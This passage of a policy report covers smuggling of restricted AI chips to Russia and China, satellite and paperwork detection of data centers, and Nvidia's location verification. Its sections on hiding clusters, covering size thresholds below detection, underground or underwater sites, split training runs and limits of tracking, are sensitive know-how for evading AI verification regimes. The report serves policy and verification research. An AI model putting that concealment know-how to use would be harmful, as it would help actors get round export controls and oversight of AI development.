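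Shipping documents listed Malaysia as the country of origin for at least 834 of the servers. Indian records show 1,407 servers of this model arriving from Malaysia between March and August, more than enough to supply Shreya. A Dell subsidiary in India had ordered the servers from Dell's Singapore branch, but it is unclear how they got from there to Shreya. Dell says it stopped selling to Russia in February 2022 and takes action against partners who break export rules.

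The US and the EU both restrict these servers, and US rules also cover reexports from India. But India has not joined the sanctions, so Shreya broke no Indian law. It did not need dummy servers or false labels, and reporters could count the shipments because its paperwork named the product.

Shreya's founder started the company in Moscow in 1995, and Russia is its main export market. Between January 2022 and August 2024 it sold $22 million of medicines there, less than a tenth of what the servers cost. It owed about 85% of its debt to Promsvyazbank, a state-owned bank that finances the Russian defense industry. Its first known shipment of computer hardware, in September 2022, was worth $755,000.

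### The Treasury's much lower figure

Three days after Bloomberg published its investigation, the US government sanctioned Shreya and a Russian wholesaler it called "Mein Chein", apparently Main Chain. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) says that Shreya had sent Russia hundreds of shipments since 2023, totaling "tens of millions of dollars" and including servers designed for AI.

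The two accounts differ widely. At Shreya's average price, $20 million would buy about 77 servers with 600 chips in total, and even $99 million would buy only about 380 servers with 3,000 chips. The Treasury may have used older data or counted only the shipments it could verify. Bloomberg's figure has more support because the number of servers, the average price and the Indian import records are consistent with each other. But it depends on commercial trade databases, and nobody has publicly traced the servers to a Russian data center.

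The Treasury can impose sanctions without going to court, so the listing doesn't establish how many chips Shreya sent. The listing also may not have stopped the trade. Shreya had dropped two earlier Russian customers two months before the United States sanctioned them, and had moved its business to Main Chain, a company founded in January 2023 whose director had previously run two small tourism companies. Main Chain also bought from Hayers Infotech, another Indian company registered at Shreya's address. Together, Shreya and Hayers exported $434 million worth of high-tech goods to Russia between February 2022 and August 2024.

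### Chinese dealers who advertise to Russians

The 2026 reporting on Russia is mostly about offers to sell chips rather than deliveries. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes an investigation in which WireScreen, a firm that researches Chinese companies, found several Chinese dealers who claimed they could supply restricted Nvidia chips to Russia. One of them, Foshan Runli Technology, has posted dozens of such offers on its Russian-language Telegram channel since November 2025.

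On October 12, 2026, Runli offered 80 servers with Nvidia B300 chips. It said the servers were in Malaysia and could travel through Hong Kong to Russia. At eight chips each, they would contain 640 B300s, or about 1,600 H100e. Reuters reported in April that such servers sold for around $1 million each on China's gray market. At that price, the 80 servers would be worth about $80 million.

There is no evidence that Runli sold these servers, or even that it had them. Trade records show that Runli has shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies over the past three years, but they don't show who made the processors. One of its customers was PSK Patriot, a St. Petersburg electronics company that says it works on state defense orders. The EU sanctioned PSK Patriot in October 2026.

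The US rule of November 19 makes Runli's route riskier, because it requires a license even to transfer advanced chips within Malaysia. Runli told its followers that day that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed legal reexport. Sending the chips to Russia was already illegal under US law, and the new rule does nothing about servers already in Hong Kong.

Totals for Russia's illicit technology imports are a poor guide to how many AI chips it gets. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) cites a Senate report that put Russia's imports of materials for military production at $8.8 billion from January to October 2023. But the chips found in Russian missiles are mostly cheap, common parts. One Hong Kong company on the U.S. Treasury list made more than 6,000 shipments worth just over $3.6 million, or about $600 per shipment. Another,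 Afox, sent Russian government contractors over $100 million worth of goods, including computers, but the Treasury doesn't say what processors they contained.

### What 8,900 H100s could do

The table compares the Russian lots with Colossus 2 and with the 186,000 H100s that could have trained Grok 4 in 90 days. It also includes the estimated cluster behind Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model.

| Lot | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 | Share of Grok 4 cluster |
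|---|---|---|---|
| Shreya, all 1,111 servers | about 8,900 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Shreya, servers with confirmed H100s | about 8,000 | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Shreya, at the Treasury's value | 600 to 3,000 | 0.05% to 0.3% | 0.3% to 1.6% |
| Runli's offer, no known delivery | 1,600 | 0.14% | 0.9% |
| Kimi K3's estimated cluster | about 11,000 | 1.0% | 6% |

At 35% utilization, all the Shreya servers together could repeat GPT-4's training in about 80 days and Kimi K3's in about three months. Repeating Grok 4's would take more than five years. The servers would need about 12 MW of power before cooling, so electricity would not be a serious obstacle.

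If the estimates for Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek models are roughly right, a few thousand chips are enough for a very capable model. An Nvidia spokesperson suggested a much higher threshold, telling The New York Times that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. By that standard, the Shreya lot is less than a tenth of what a serious project needs. But he was responding to evidence that the Chinese military had sought Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia has an interest in making small purchases look harmless.

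Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes a Russian proposal for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. Shreya's servers would provide nearly enough chips for the smallest of them. All ten together would have 9% to 13% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The proposal doesn't show that Russia has bought the chips.

Russian models show little sign of having been trained on a frontier-size cluster. The best one ranks 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users compare models, according to *Putin wanted AI supremacy*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. Some leading Russian models are based on Chinese models with published weights.

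The importers may have divided the servers among many customers. Main Chain describes itself as a wholesaler, and no public record shows the final recipients. WireScreen thinks advanced chips in Russia mainly serve the defense industry, and TechRadar suggests design, simulation and model training as likely uses for a large server. Russia also lacks people to build a frontier model. Anna Fedosova, who used to work in the Russian technology sector, told the Journal that 70% to 80% of the country's best AI workers had left. This is her personal estimate, but it would help explain why a Chinese startup could do much more with a similar number of chips.

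### Why Russia buys less than China

Getting chips into the country is probably not Russia's main problem. Shreya could export servers from India openly, while smugglers supplying China had to deceive inspectors in Thailand and Taiwan. Russia also has routes through Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China itself. Russian buyers could also pay more easily in India. David O'Sullivan, the EU's chief sanctions official, attributed the growth of the Indian route to the "huge volume of rupees" that Russia had earned by selling oil there.

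Still, Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI seem to have fallen sharply. They were 84% below their prewar level, apparently in 2024, according to the Journal's analysis of UN trade data. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of these imports, up from about 22% in 2021.

These figures probably leave out chips that arrive inside servers. If the 8% that came from elsewhere had included Shreya's $300 million worth of servers, Russia's total imports in the category would have been at least $3.75 billion, and the 84% fall would imply an implausibly high prewar total of more than $23 billion a year. Servers have their own customs code, so the Journal may have counted chips and parts but not complete machines. If so, the real decline in AI computing imports could be smaller than 84%.

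Russia could afford another batch of servers like Shreya's. Sberbank, the state-owned bank that leads the country's AI work, recently paid $356 million for a stake in an electronics maker, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. But Huawei's Horinger site cost about 20 times as much as the Shreya servers, and Colossus 2 cost more than 100 times as much. Russian AI companies raised only about $30 million in venture funding, enough for about 115 servers at Shreya's prices, in the year that OpenAI raised more than $6 billion.

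The market for resale is also small. Russia doesn't enforce American export controls, so a dealer in Moscow can sell restricted chips as freely as one in Shenzhen, but to far fewer potential customers. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) puts the whole Russian market for AI software at about $318 million in 2025, hardly more than the cost of Shreya's servers. In a survey it cites, the GPU most widely used by Russian companies was Nvidia's A4000, a modest workstation card. Use of GPUs in Russian clouds rose sixfold in the year to the first half of 2026, but the article doesn't give the number of chips involved.

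A smuggler can bring a few hundred chips into China without a buyer lined up and expect dealers to take them, but in Russia he would probably want a firm order first. This may be why only two importers appear in the Shreya data, while estimates for China assume dozens of dealers. With so few intermediaries, sanctions on one supplier can have a larger effect. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive, told the Journal that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale".

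Russian buyers must also compete with Chinese ones. A dealer in Hong Kong who can get $1 million for a B300 server in Shenzhen has no reason to send it to Russia for less. At that price, the $300 million paid for Shreya's 1,111 servers would buy 300 B300 servers, or about 6,000 H100 equivalents. According to Engadget, US officials think smugglers have brought more than 115,000 restricted chips into China, about 13 times as many as were in Shreya's servers.

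China can use Huawei's chips when it can't get Nvidia's, but Russia's own hardware isn't yet competitive for frontier AI. Russian manufacturers hope to make 28-nanometer chips by 2030, while American ones are moving to the far more advanced 2-nanometer generation. Sberbank relies on stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and Russian hardware, and it now wants Huawei's Ascend chips. But Huawei doesn't make enough for its Chinese customers, so Sberbank's supply would depend on how many Beijing and Huawei are willing to spare.

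### Iran and North Korea

Gerut lists Iran among the countries that American chip controls target but describes no shipment of AI chips there. None of the smuggling cases above has a known buyer in Iran or North Korea, though either country may still have restricted chips.

Small purchases would be easy to miss. Bloomberg could find the Shreya shipments because Indian trade data identified the servers. If an Iranian or North Korean agent bought a few servers from a dealer in Shenzhen, the sale might leave no public record. American investigators also concentrate on China. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles such cases, told Gerut that "anything with a China nexus" was the top enforcement priority. A purchase as large as Shreya's would be harder to hide, though Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips before prosecutors charged anyone.

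Many of the same limits on volume probably apply to Iran and North Korea, but there is less evidence about them than about Russia. The economist Aleksei Kiselev, as summarized by bne IntelliNews, argues that sanctions in the 2010s at first helped Iranian companies build local versions of Amazon and Uber, but that members of the elite then seized the successful ones. If he is right, Iran has fewer private technology companies that could place large orders for chips.

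Neither government needs to train a large model to use one. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 chips, which would fill eight servers. At Shreya's prices, the servers would cost about $2.1 million.

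## Planned data centers in western China and the problem of hiding a cluster

Eight servers fit in an ordinary equipment room, but a cluster of tens of thousands of chips needs large buildings, a lot of power and, usually, official approval. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI ambitions* (2025) drew on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, and found that Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in about three dozen data centers in the western deserts.

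### The desert sites

Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* says about 80,500 of the chips, all H100s and H200s, are planned for a single state-owned data center in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. That site would have about the same computing capacity as Huawei's site at Horinger, or 7% of Colossus 2's. At 35% utilization, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about seven months. It would need roughly as many chips as Company-1, the Supermicro customer in Thailand, is thought to have bought in two years. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, Xinjiang's plentiful solar, wind and coal power makes it attractive for such projects.

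The reporters could confirm much less on the ground. They found a data center under construction on the outskirts of Yiwu, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. (Despite that headline, the article describes chips that companies planned to install.) Eight data center operators ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then canceled. The documents did not explain how anyone would obtain the chips, and the companies and officials involved declined to comment. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so. It also found no evidence that the smaller numbers already in the country had gone to centralized sites.

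None of the people familiar with the US investigations had known about the construction in Xinjiang. They all believed there were banned chips in China, but they knew of no smuggling network sophisticated enough to obtain more than 100,000 of them and send them to one place. The Decoder reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, regarded chip smuggling to China as a fact. Nvidia responded that smuggled products were no basis for an efficient data center.

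The officials' doubts about supply look weaker now. When Bloomberg interviewed them, Company-1 had already sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China, if the later indictment is right. By October 2026, US officials thought smugglers had brought in 115,000 or more chips, according to Engadget. But a large total does not show that anyone gathered the chips in one place. There appears to be no public account of which chips, if any, the Yiwu compound has received.

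### What gives a large site away

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find AI data centers. They start with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and existing databases, and then look for the site in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, stands around the building or on its roof.
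- Backup generators stand in a row beside the building, often with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In China it is often inside a plain rectangular building, but the cables still come out of it.

A rough location can be enough to find a data center. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the area for freshly cleared land. They recognized the data center because its buildings matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

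Paperwork often reveals details about a data center. American data centers normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications can include blueprints, the owner's name and the capacity of each generator. Publication rules vary widely between countries, and a government that wanted to hide a project could keep its tenders off the internet. The local authorities and companies in Xinjiang evidently did not try to hide their projects, since their documents named the restricted chips.

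Construction on this scale also involves many people, any of whom might talk or post a photograph. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers for about two years, on a plot larger than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to encourage tips through a whistleblower program at BIS, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Rewards may work better on freight agents in Malaysia than on employees of a state-owned data center in Xinjiang, who would take a much greater risk by reporting.

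*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that suppliers' public statements and private records could also reveal a hidden site. Network traffic is probably less useful, because the chips in a training cluster mostly exchange data with one another inside the site.

### How Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a good idea of how much power a site can use. Epoch AI's researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. They then calculate

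IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computing hardware, such as lighting. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power.

Images taken over time show when each building starts operating. At Horinger, Epoch AI counted Building 1 as operational from June 11, 2025, because colored streaks on some of the cooling fans suggested they were turning. In March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers, but there was no visible water vapor above them, and a crane still stood over the building. Epoch did not count it until May, when streaks appeared on the fans and cars were parked in front. Epoch left out the campus's North Zone, which lacks the cooling capacity typical of AI work.

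The local government reported that Building 2 had completed an acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI assumed that installing the servers would take three more months and projected that the building would open around December 22, bringing the site to the equivalent of 104,000 H100s.

An estimate of computing capacity based on power depends heavily on the type of chip. If Horinger ran Blackwells as efficiently as Colossus 2 does, its 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e, two and a half times the actual estimate. Misidentifying the chips could therefore cause a much larger error than the cooling model is likely to produce.

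The cooling model has been fairly accurate where the researchers could check it. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly what a permit listed. Where they had another figure to compare it with, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. But they had tuned the model partly on the same data, so its errors could be larger at new sites. Product specifications suggest that actual capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate.

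Misidentifying the equipment causes worse errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious external fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Some of the work would also be hard for outsiders to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyze the images.

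In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. Most of the rest is probably not hidden. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, and many data centers under 100 MW have attracted little attention.

### Existence, hardware and use

An observer can know that a site exists without knowing its contents, or know both without knowing its purpose. The table compares the evidence for Horinger and Yiwu.

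| Question | Usual evidence | Horinger | Yiwu compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site exist? | Images, permits, tenders | Yes | Under construction in 2025 |
| Does it run AI chips? | Cooling, power, company statements | Very likely | Planned; not confirmed |
| Which chips? | Filings, supply records, inspection | Probably Ascend 910B and 910C | H100 and H200 in the plans; none confirmed |
| What do they train? | Staff, leaks, published models | Images cannot show this | Unknown |

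Heavy, steady power use does not prove that a site runs AI chips, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run around the clock. The US alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Cooling equipment can indicate densely packed computers, but Nvidia and Huawei servers release the same kind of heat. The identification of the chips at Horinger is based on Huawei's ownership and on which chips were available at the time.

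Training is even harder to observe. DePue could look for traces of Blackwell chips only in published models, and those traces did not show where the chips were. So analysts could know about a data center and a model without knowing that the model was trained there.

### How small a hidden site has to be

Most research on hidden clusters concerns a possible international agreement to limit AI development, which a government could break by using chips it had kept secret. Wasil and colleagues (2024) and Baker and colleagues list many ways to look for such chips, but this literature did not assess how small a cluster must be for these methods to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried to find that limit in *How to Catch a GPU*. They concluded that satellites can reliably identify a data center of about 10,000 H100e if nobody has tried to hide it, and that detection becomes much harder below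 that size.

| Size | Power | Cooling | What else has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The limit of 10,000 comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. By this standard, most individual smuggling cases involved too few chips to fill a data center that the classifier would recognize. Hao Global's 1,776 chips would need about 2.5 MW, and the Taiwan servers would need even less. The Yiwu compound would need about 113 MW before cooling, which is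 far above the limit.

Larger sites are possible if their operators hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents with full confidence, though 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

A hidden cluster's power use would not necessarily expose it. According to Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred MW. A state could therefore plausibly power a cluster without using the public grid. It could also build the cluster into a hillside, since the methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other works, although the cluster would still have to release its heat somewhere.

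In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined a training run with 100,000 H100e on the seabed. They estimated that it would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 sealed pods. Existing submarine cables can carry that much power, the sea provides cooling, and satellites would be unlikely to see the pods in operation. But building them would involve a few specialized shipyards and perhaps 20 to 30 suitable cable-laying ships, which other countries can track.

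Maintenance would be the greater obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians often have to unplug a network component or clean a fiber connection by hand, which they cannot do inside a sealed pod. The operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays.

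Teague and colleagues therefore consider it easier to hide a cluster underground, and easier still in an ordinary industrial building. Trucks and workers attract no attention at a factory, and an existing plant may already have a large power connection. Even there, the operator would need a steady supply of spare parts and enough trained staff to deal with a failure every half hour.

China would not currently need elaborate measures to hide a cluster, because no agreement requires Chinese operators to declare their chips or admit inspectors. The simplest hiding place is a known data center. American analysts can count the cooling towers at an ordinary cloud site, but the building would look much the same from above if its owner replaced some of the Huawei servers with Nvidia ones. The owner would only have to keep the chip names out of public tenders, as many Chinese institutions may already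 do.

### Estimates of covert capacity

Most published estimates of how much computing power could be hidden start from the number of chips that exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The rest include 1.12 million attributed to China in general and 3.36 million with other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, and they use that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

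The bound is not strict, because a known owner could move chips to an undeclared site. A million chips without a known owner are much more likely to belong to thousands of small buyers than to one secret project.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, produced more optimistic figures for Plan A, its proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mainly by looking at giant data centers and the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, say a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared projects.

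If such a search had missed 1.5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, it would have missed about 330,000 H100e, half of Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips smuggled into China by then. For the search to miss so little, the Chinese government would have to help find most of the smuggled chips, as Plan A requires. Without that help, investigators using Nvidia's records would trace the chips only as far as a company in Bangkok or Singapore.

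The same project's model of covert programs gives a larger number. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median of 1.5 million H100e for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. That would exceed the capacity of Colossus 2 in mid-2026. It is also several times 1.5% of the 2025 stock, so the model must assume a much larger future world stock or additional sources of chips. A follow-up to *Plan A* describes the model as the project's current best guess and asks others to improve it.

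These estimates describe what a government might hold back from a future agreement, including chips it bought or made legally. They do not describe an existing hidden cluster, and nobody has published evidence of one.

### Splitting a training run between sites

A state could also divide a cluster among several buildings, each too small to attract attention. At 10,000 H100e per building, the 186,000 H100s that could have trained Grok 4 in 90 days would need 19 buildings. Connecting the sites would be difficult, because the chips pool their results after each training step, and those results are roughly as large as the model itself.

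Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Sending that much from one site to another over a link of 400 gigabits per second takes 112 seconds. If the chips need 20 seconds to compute each training step and then wait for the transfer, each step takes 132 seconds. At that rate, a run that would take three months in one building takes more than a year and a half when split between two sites.

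Engineers can avoid most of this delay by letting each site work alone for a while before sharing its results. With one exchange every 100 steps, the run in this example would be only about 6% slower. They can also compress the data or send it while the chips keep computing. The newsletter Import AI (February 2025) reported that Google DeepMind had found a way to make training across sites about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. It noted that such methods undermine an assumption behind much AI policy, that governments can control AI development by watching large data centers.

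However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from each step. A slow or broken site can also hold up the others. The 6% is only an illustration, because the time lost depends on the model, the network and the method.

There is little public evidence on the size of training runs split across data centers. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models, in 2023, across several of its own data centers, so this can work for a frontier model when one company controls the whole network. The closest Chinese example is Kimi K3, if The Information's sources are right that Moonshot used separate data centers. That run was probably about a twentieth the size of Grok 4's.

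Chinese media reports relayed in Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* go much further, claiming that a 2,000-kilometer optical network connecting 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl, a data center contractor, calls the claim remarkable and says it still needs validation. One demonstration would also be weak evidence of how the network would perform in a months-long run with tens of thousands of chips.

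Splitting a cluster across several sites makes each one less conspicuous but involves more people. Every site needs its own staff, power contract and spare parts, and someone has to provide fast connections between the sites. Baker and colleagues argue that interviews and whistleblower programs could still expose a highly dispersed project because it would probably have many accomplices.

### Checking where the chips are

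Regulators can also track the chips instead of looking for buildings. The location software Nvidia promised on November 30, 2026, is Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that neoclouds outside the United States will have to use it so that BIS can audit where their chips are.

Nvidia's data center chips carry a digital certificate from the factory. The software collects readings such as temperature, power use and network delay, and the system signs them with the certificate and sends them to Nvidia's servers, according to CafeF's Vietnamese-language article *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*. A replica like those in the Supermicro case has no working chip, so it could not produce a valid signature.

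The delay gives a rough location because signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Johor, so a signal from a server in Johor to a chip in Shanghai and back takes at least about 38 milliseconds. An owner can slow the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but not closer. Nvidia told Reuters in 2025 that the accuracy would match that of other internet-based location services, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to find a particular building.

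Nvidia's tracking tool depends on the customer's cooperation. Customers install it on their own servers, and it has no GPS receiver and cannot switch a chip off remotely, according to World Journal's Chinese-language *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. A chip that stops reporting may have been smuggled into China, or it may be broken or unplugged. Someone then has to visit the site to find out why, and Nvidia plans more physical inspections after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

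Fleet Intelligence's coverage is also small so far, at just over 100,000 chips. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported and about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia planned to offer the location feature first on Blackwell chips, which have better security features than Hoppers. Delay-based checks can also work on older chips. According to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, developers have demonstrated them on H100s.

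Congress has considered making such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would, within 180 days of becoming law, require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would then have a year to study further measures, such as protection against tampering and ways to verify what a chip is computing. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that a House committee approved its version 42–0 on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the charges in the Supermicro case a week earlier had made the bill more urgent.

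In July, Senate negotiators planned to add the bill to the annual defense policy act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On November 30, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries was still calling for the act to restrict technology reaching China.

Nvidia has objected to "kill switches" and backdoors in its chips. According to the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters of the bill reply that its text cannot be read to require a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. The Chinese government is suspicious even of location checks, and its cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors.

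Investigators can use the checks to learn that a shipment has disappeared, but without a way to disable the chips, they cannot stop anyone from using them. The checks also do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already brought into China, because the owners of those chips have no reason to install the software.

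## Could illicit supply be gathered into one frontier cluster unnoticed?

For smuggled chips to fill a frontier cluster unnoticed, smugglers would have to bring in enough of them, one owner would have to collect them, the routes and site would have to stay secret, and engineers would have to make the machines work together. The table compares the main cases with the 1,112,000 H100e at Colossus 2. Hao Global's figure is based on a guilty plea, while most of the others come from untested charges, press reports or trade data.

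| Case | Chips | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 | Period | How it came to light | Reported users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network described by The Information | 240,000 | up to 240,000 | up to 22% | Unclear | Press report, unverified | Unclear |
| Company-1 (Supermicro servers) | about 80,000 ordered | 70,000 to 141,000 | 6% to 13% | 2024 and 2025 | Supplier's audits, US investigation | Several; sources name Alibaba, which denies it |
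| Megaspeed, chips unaccounted for | about 50,000 | 50,000 to 125,000 | 4% to 11% | 2023 to November 2025 | Customs records compared with inventories | None established |
| Sales found by the Financial Times | about 24,000 | about 44,000 | 4% | April to July 2025 | Press investigation | Many buyers |
| Aperia | 7,300 to 10,000 | 7,300 to 10,000 | 0.7% to 0.9% | May 2024 to February 2025 | Singapore prosecution | Unknown |
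| Shreya, to Russia | about 8,900 | about 8,900 | 0.8% | April to August 2024 | Trade data | Unknown |
| Earthmade | perhaps 8,500 | perhaps 8,500 | 0.8% | At least January to October 2024 | US indictment | Chinese government, according to the FBI |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 | 0.4% | Unclear | Press report | Unknown |
| "William" | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0.2% | Unclear | Press report | An appliance maker |
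| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | 0.16% | October 2024 to May 2025 | US seizures, guilty plea | Companies in Shenzhen and Hong Kong |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | 0.14% | October 2022 to July 2025 | US charges | Unknown |
| Taiwan | 592 | about 1,480 | 0.13% | Unclear | Taiwanese prosecution | Unknown |
| Janford Realtor (four defendants) | 400 | 126 | 0.01% | From 2023 | US charges | Unknown |

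Adding the rows would count some chips twice. Megaspeed allegedly belonged to the network in the first row, and the Financial Times may have found some of Company-1's servers. The largest lot with a single reported end user is Earthmade's, at less than 1% of Colossus 2.

### Enough chips

Epoch AI's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 59% of Colossus 2's capacity, and the top of its interval is 144%. Enough chips for a cluster that size may therefore have entered the country, but only if the true total is well above the median or smuggling continued in 2026 at its 2025 pace.

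Buying enough gray-market chips to match Colossus 2 would also be expensive. Its 440,000 chips would fill 55,000 eight-chip servers, which would cost $55 billion at the $1 million that a B300 server fetched on China's gray market in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the whole Memphis site at $35.8 billion. One buyer who wanted everything on the market would probably push prices higher. Leslie Zhou, a dealer on Epoch AI's list of cases, already resold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, twice what the server maker would have charged.

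### One owner

In every diversion case that Epoch AI lists, the chips went through middlemen. A single buyer would have to outbid the other customers of dozens of dealers, or recruit the brokers who supply them. How long that buyer would need follows from a simple division:

years = capacity wanted ÷ (capacity smuggled per year × buyer's share).

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 480,000 H100s (H100e) were smuggled in 2025. At that rate, a buyer who took every smuggled chip would match today's Colossus 2 in 2.3 years, and one who took a tenth would need 23 years. The estimate is uncertain, and the time needed to match Colossus 2 by taking every chip ranges from almost six years at the low end of Epoch AI's interval to about ten months at the high end.

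Frontier clusters keep growing while the buyer accumulates chips. The next table compares the buyer's stock, assuming it starts from zero in July 2026, with the largest sites Epoch AI expects over the following year and a half.

| Date | Largest site | H100e | Stock of a buyer taking everything | Stock of a buyer taking a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Colossus 2, expanded | 1.8 million | 17% | 1.7% |
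| October 2027 | Google's Goodnight site | 2.0 million | 30% | 3% |
| January 2028 | Meta's Hyperion site | 3.7 million | 19% | 1.9% |

Construction delays and faster smuggling would both help the buyer. Epoch AI estimates that the flow of smuggled chips tripled between 2024 and 2025, but it may have fallen since. Grunewald's forecast implied less than 120,000 H100e for 2026. At that rate, even a buyer who acquired every smuggled chip would need more than nine years to gather enough for one frontier cluster.

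Chips also become obsolete. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), developers had used recent generations of chips to train frontier models for about four years on average, and that period will probably shorten as Nvidia releases new designs faster. A buyer who needs 23 years to complete a cluster would be replacing obsolete chips long before then.

### Keeping the routes secret

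Matching Colossus 2 would take about eight schemes of Company-1's size, assuming everything Company-1 bought reached China. If each scheme independently had a 25% chance of exposure, the chance that all eight went unexposed would be 0.75⁸, or 10%. The table gives the result for other assumptions.

| Target | Schemes needed | 10% risk each | 25% risk each | 50% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster that could train Grok 4 in 90 days | 2 | 81% | 56% | 25% |
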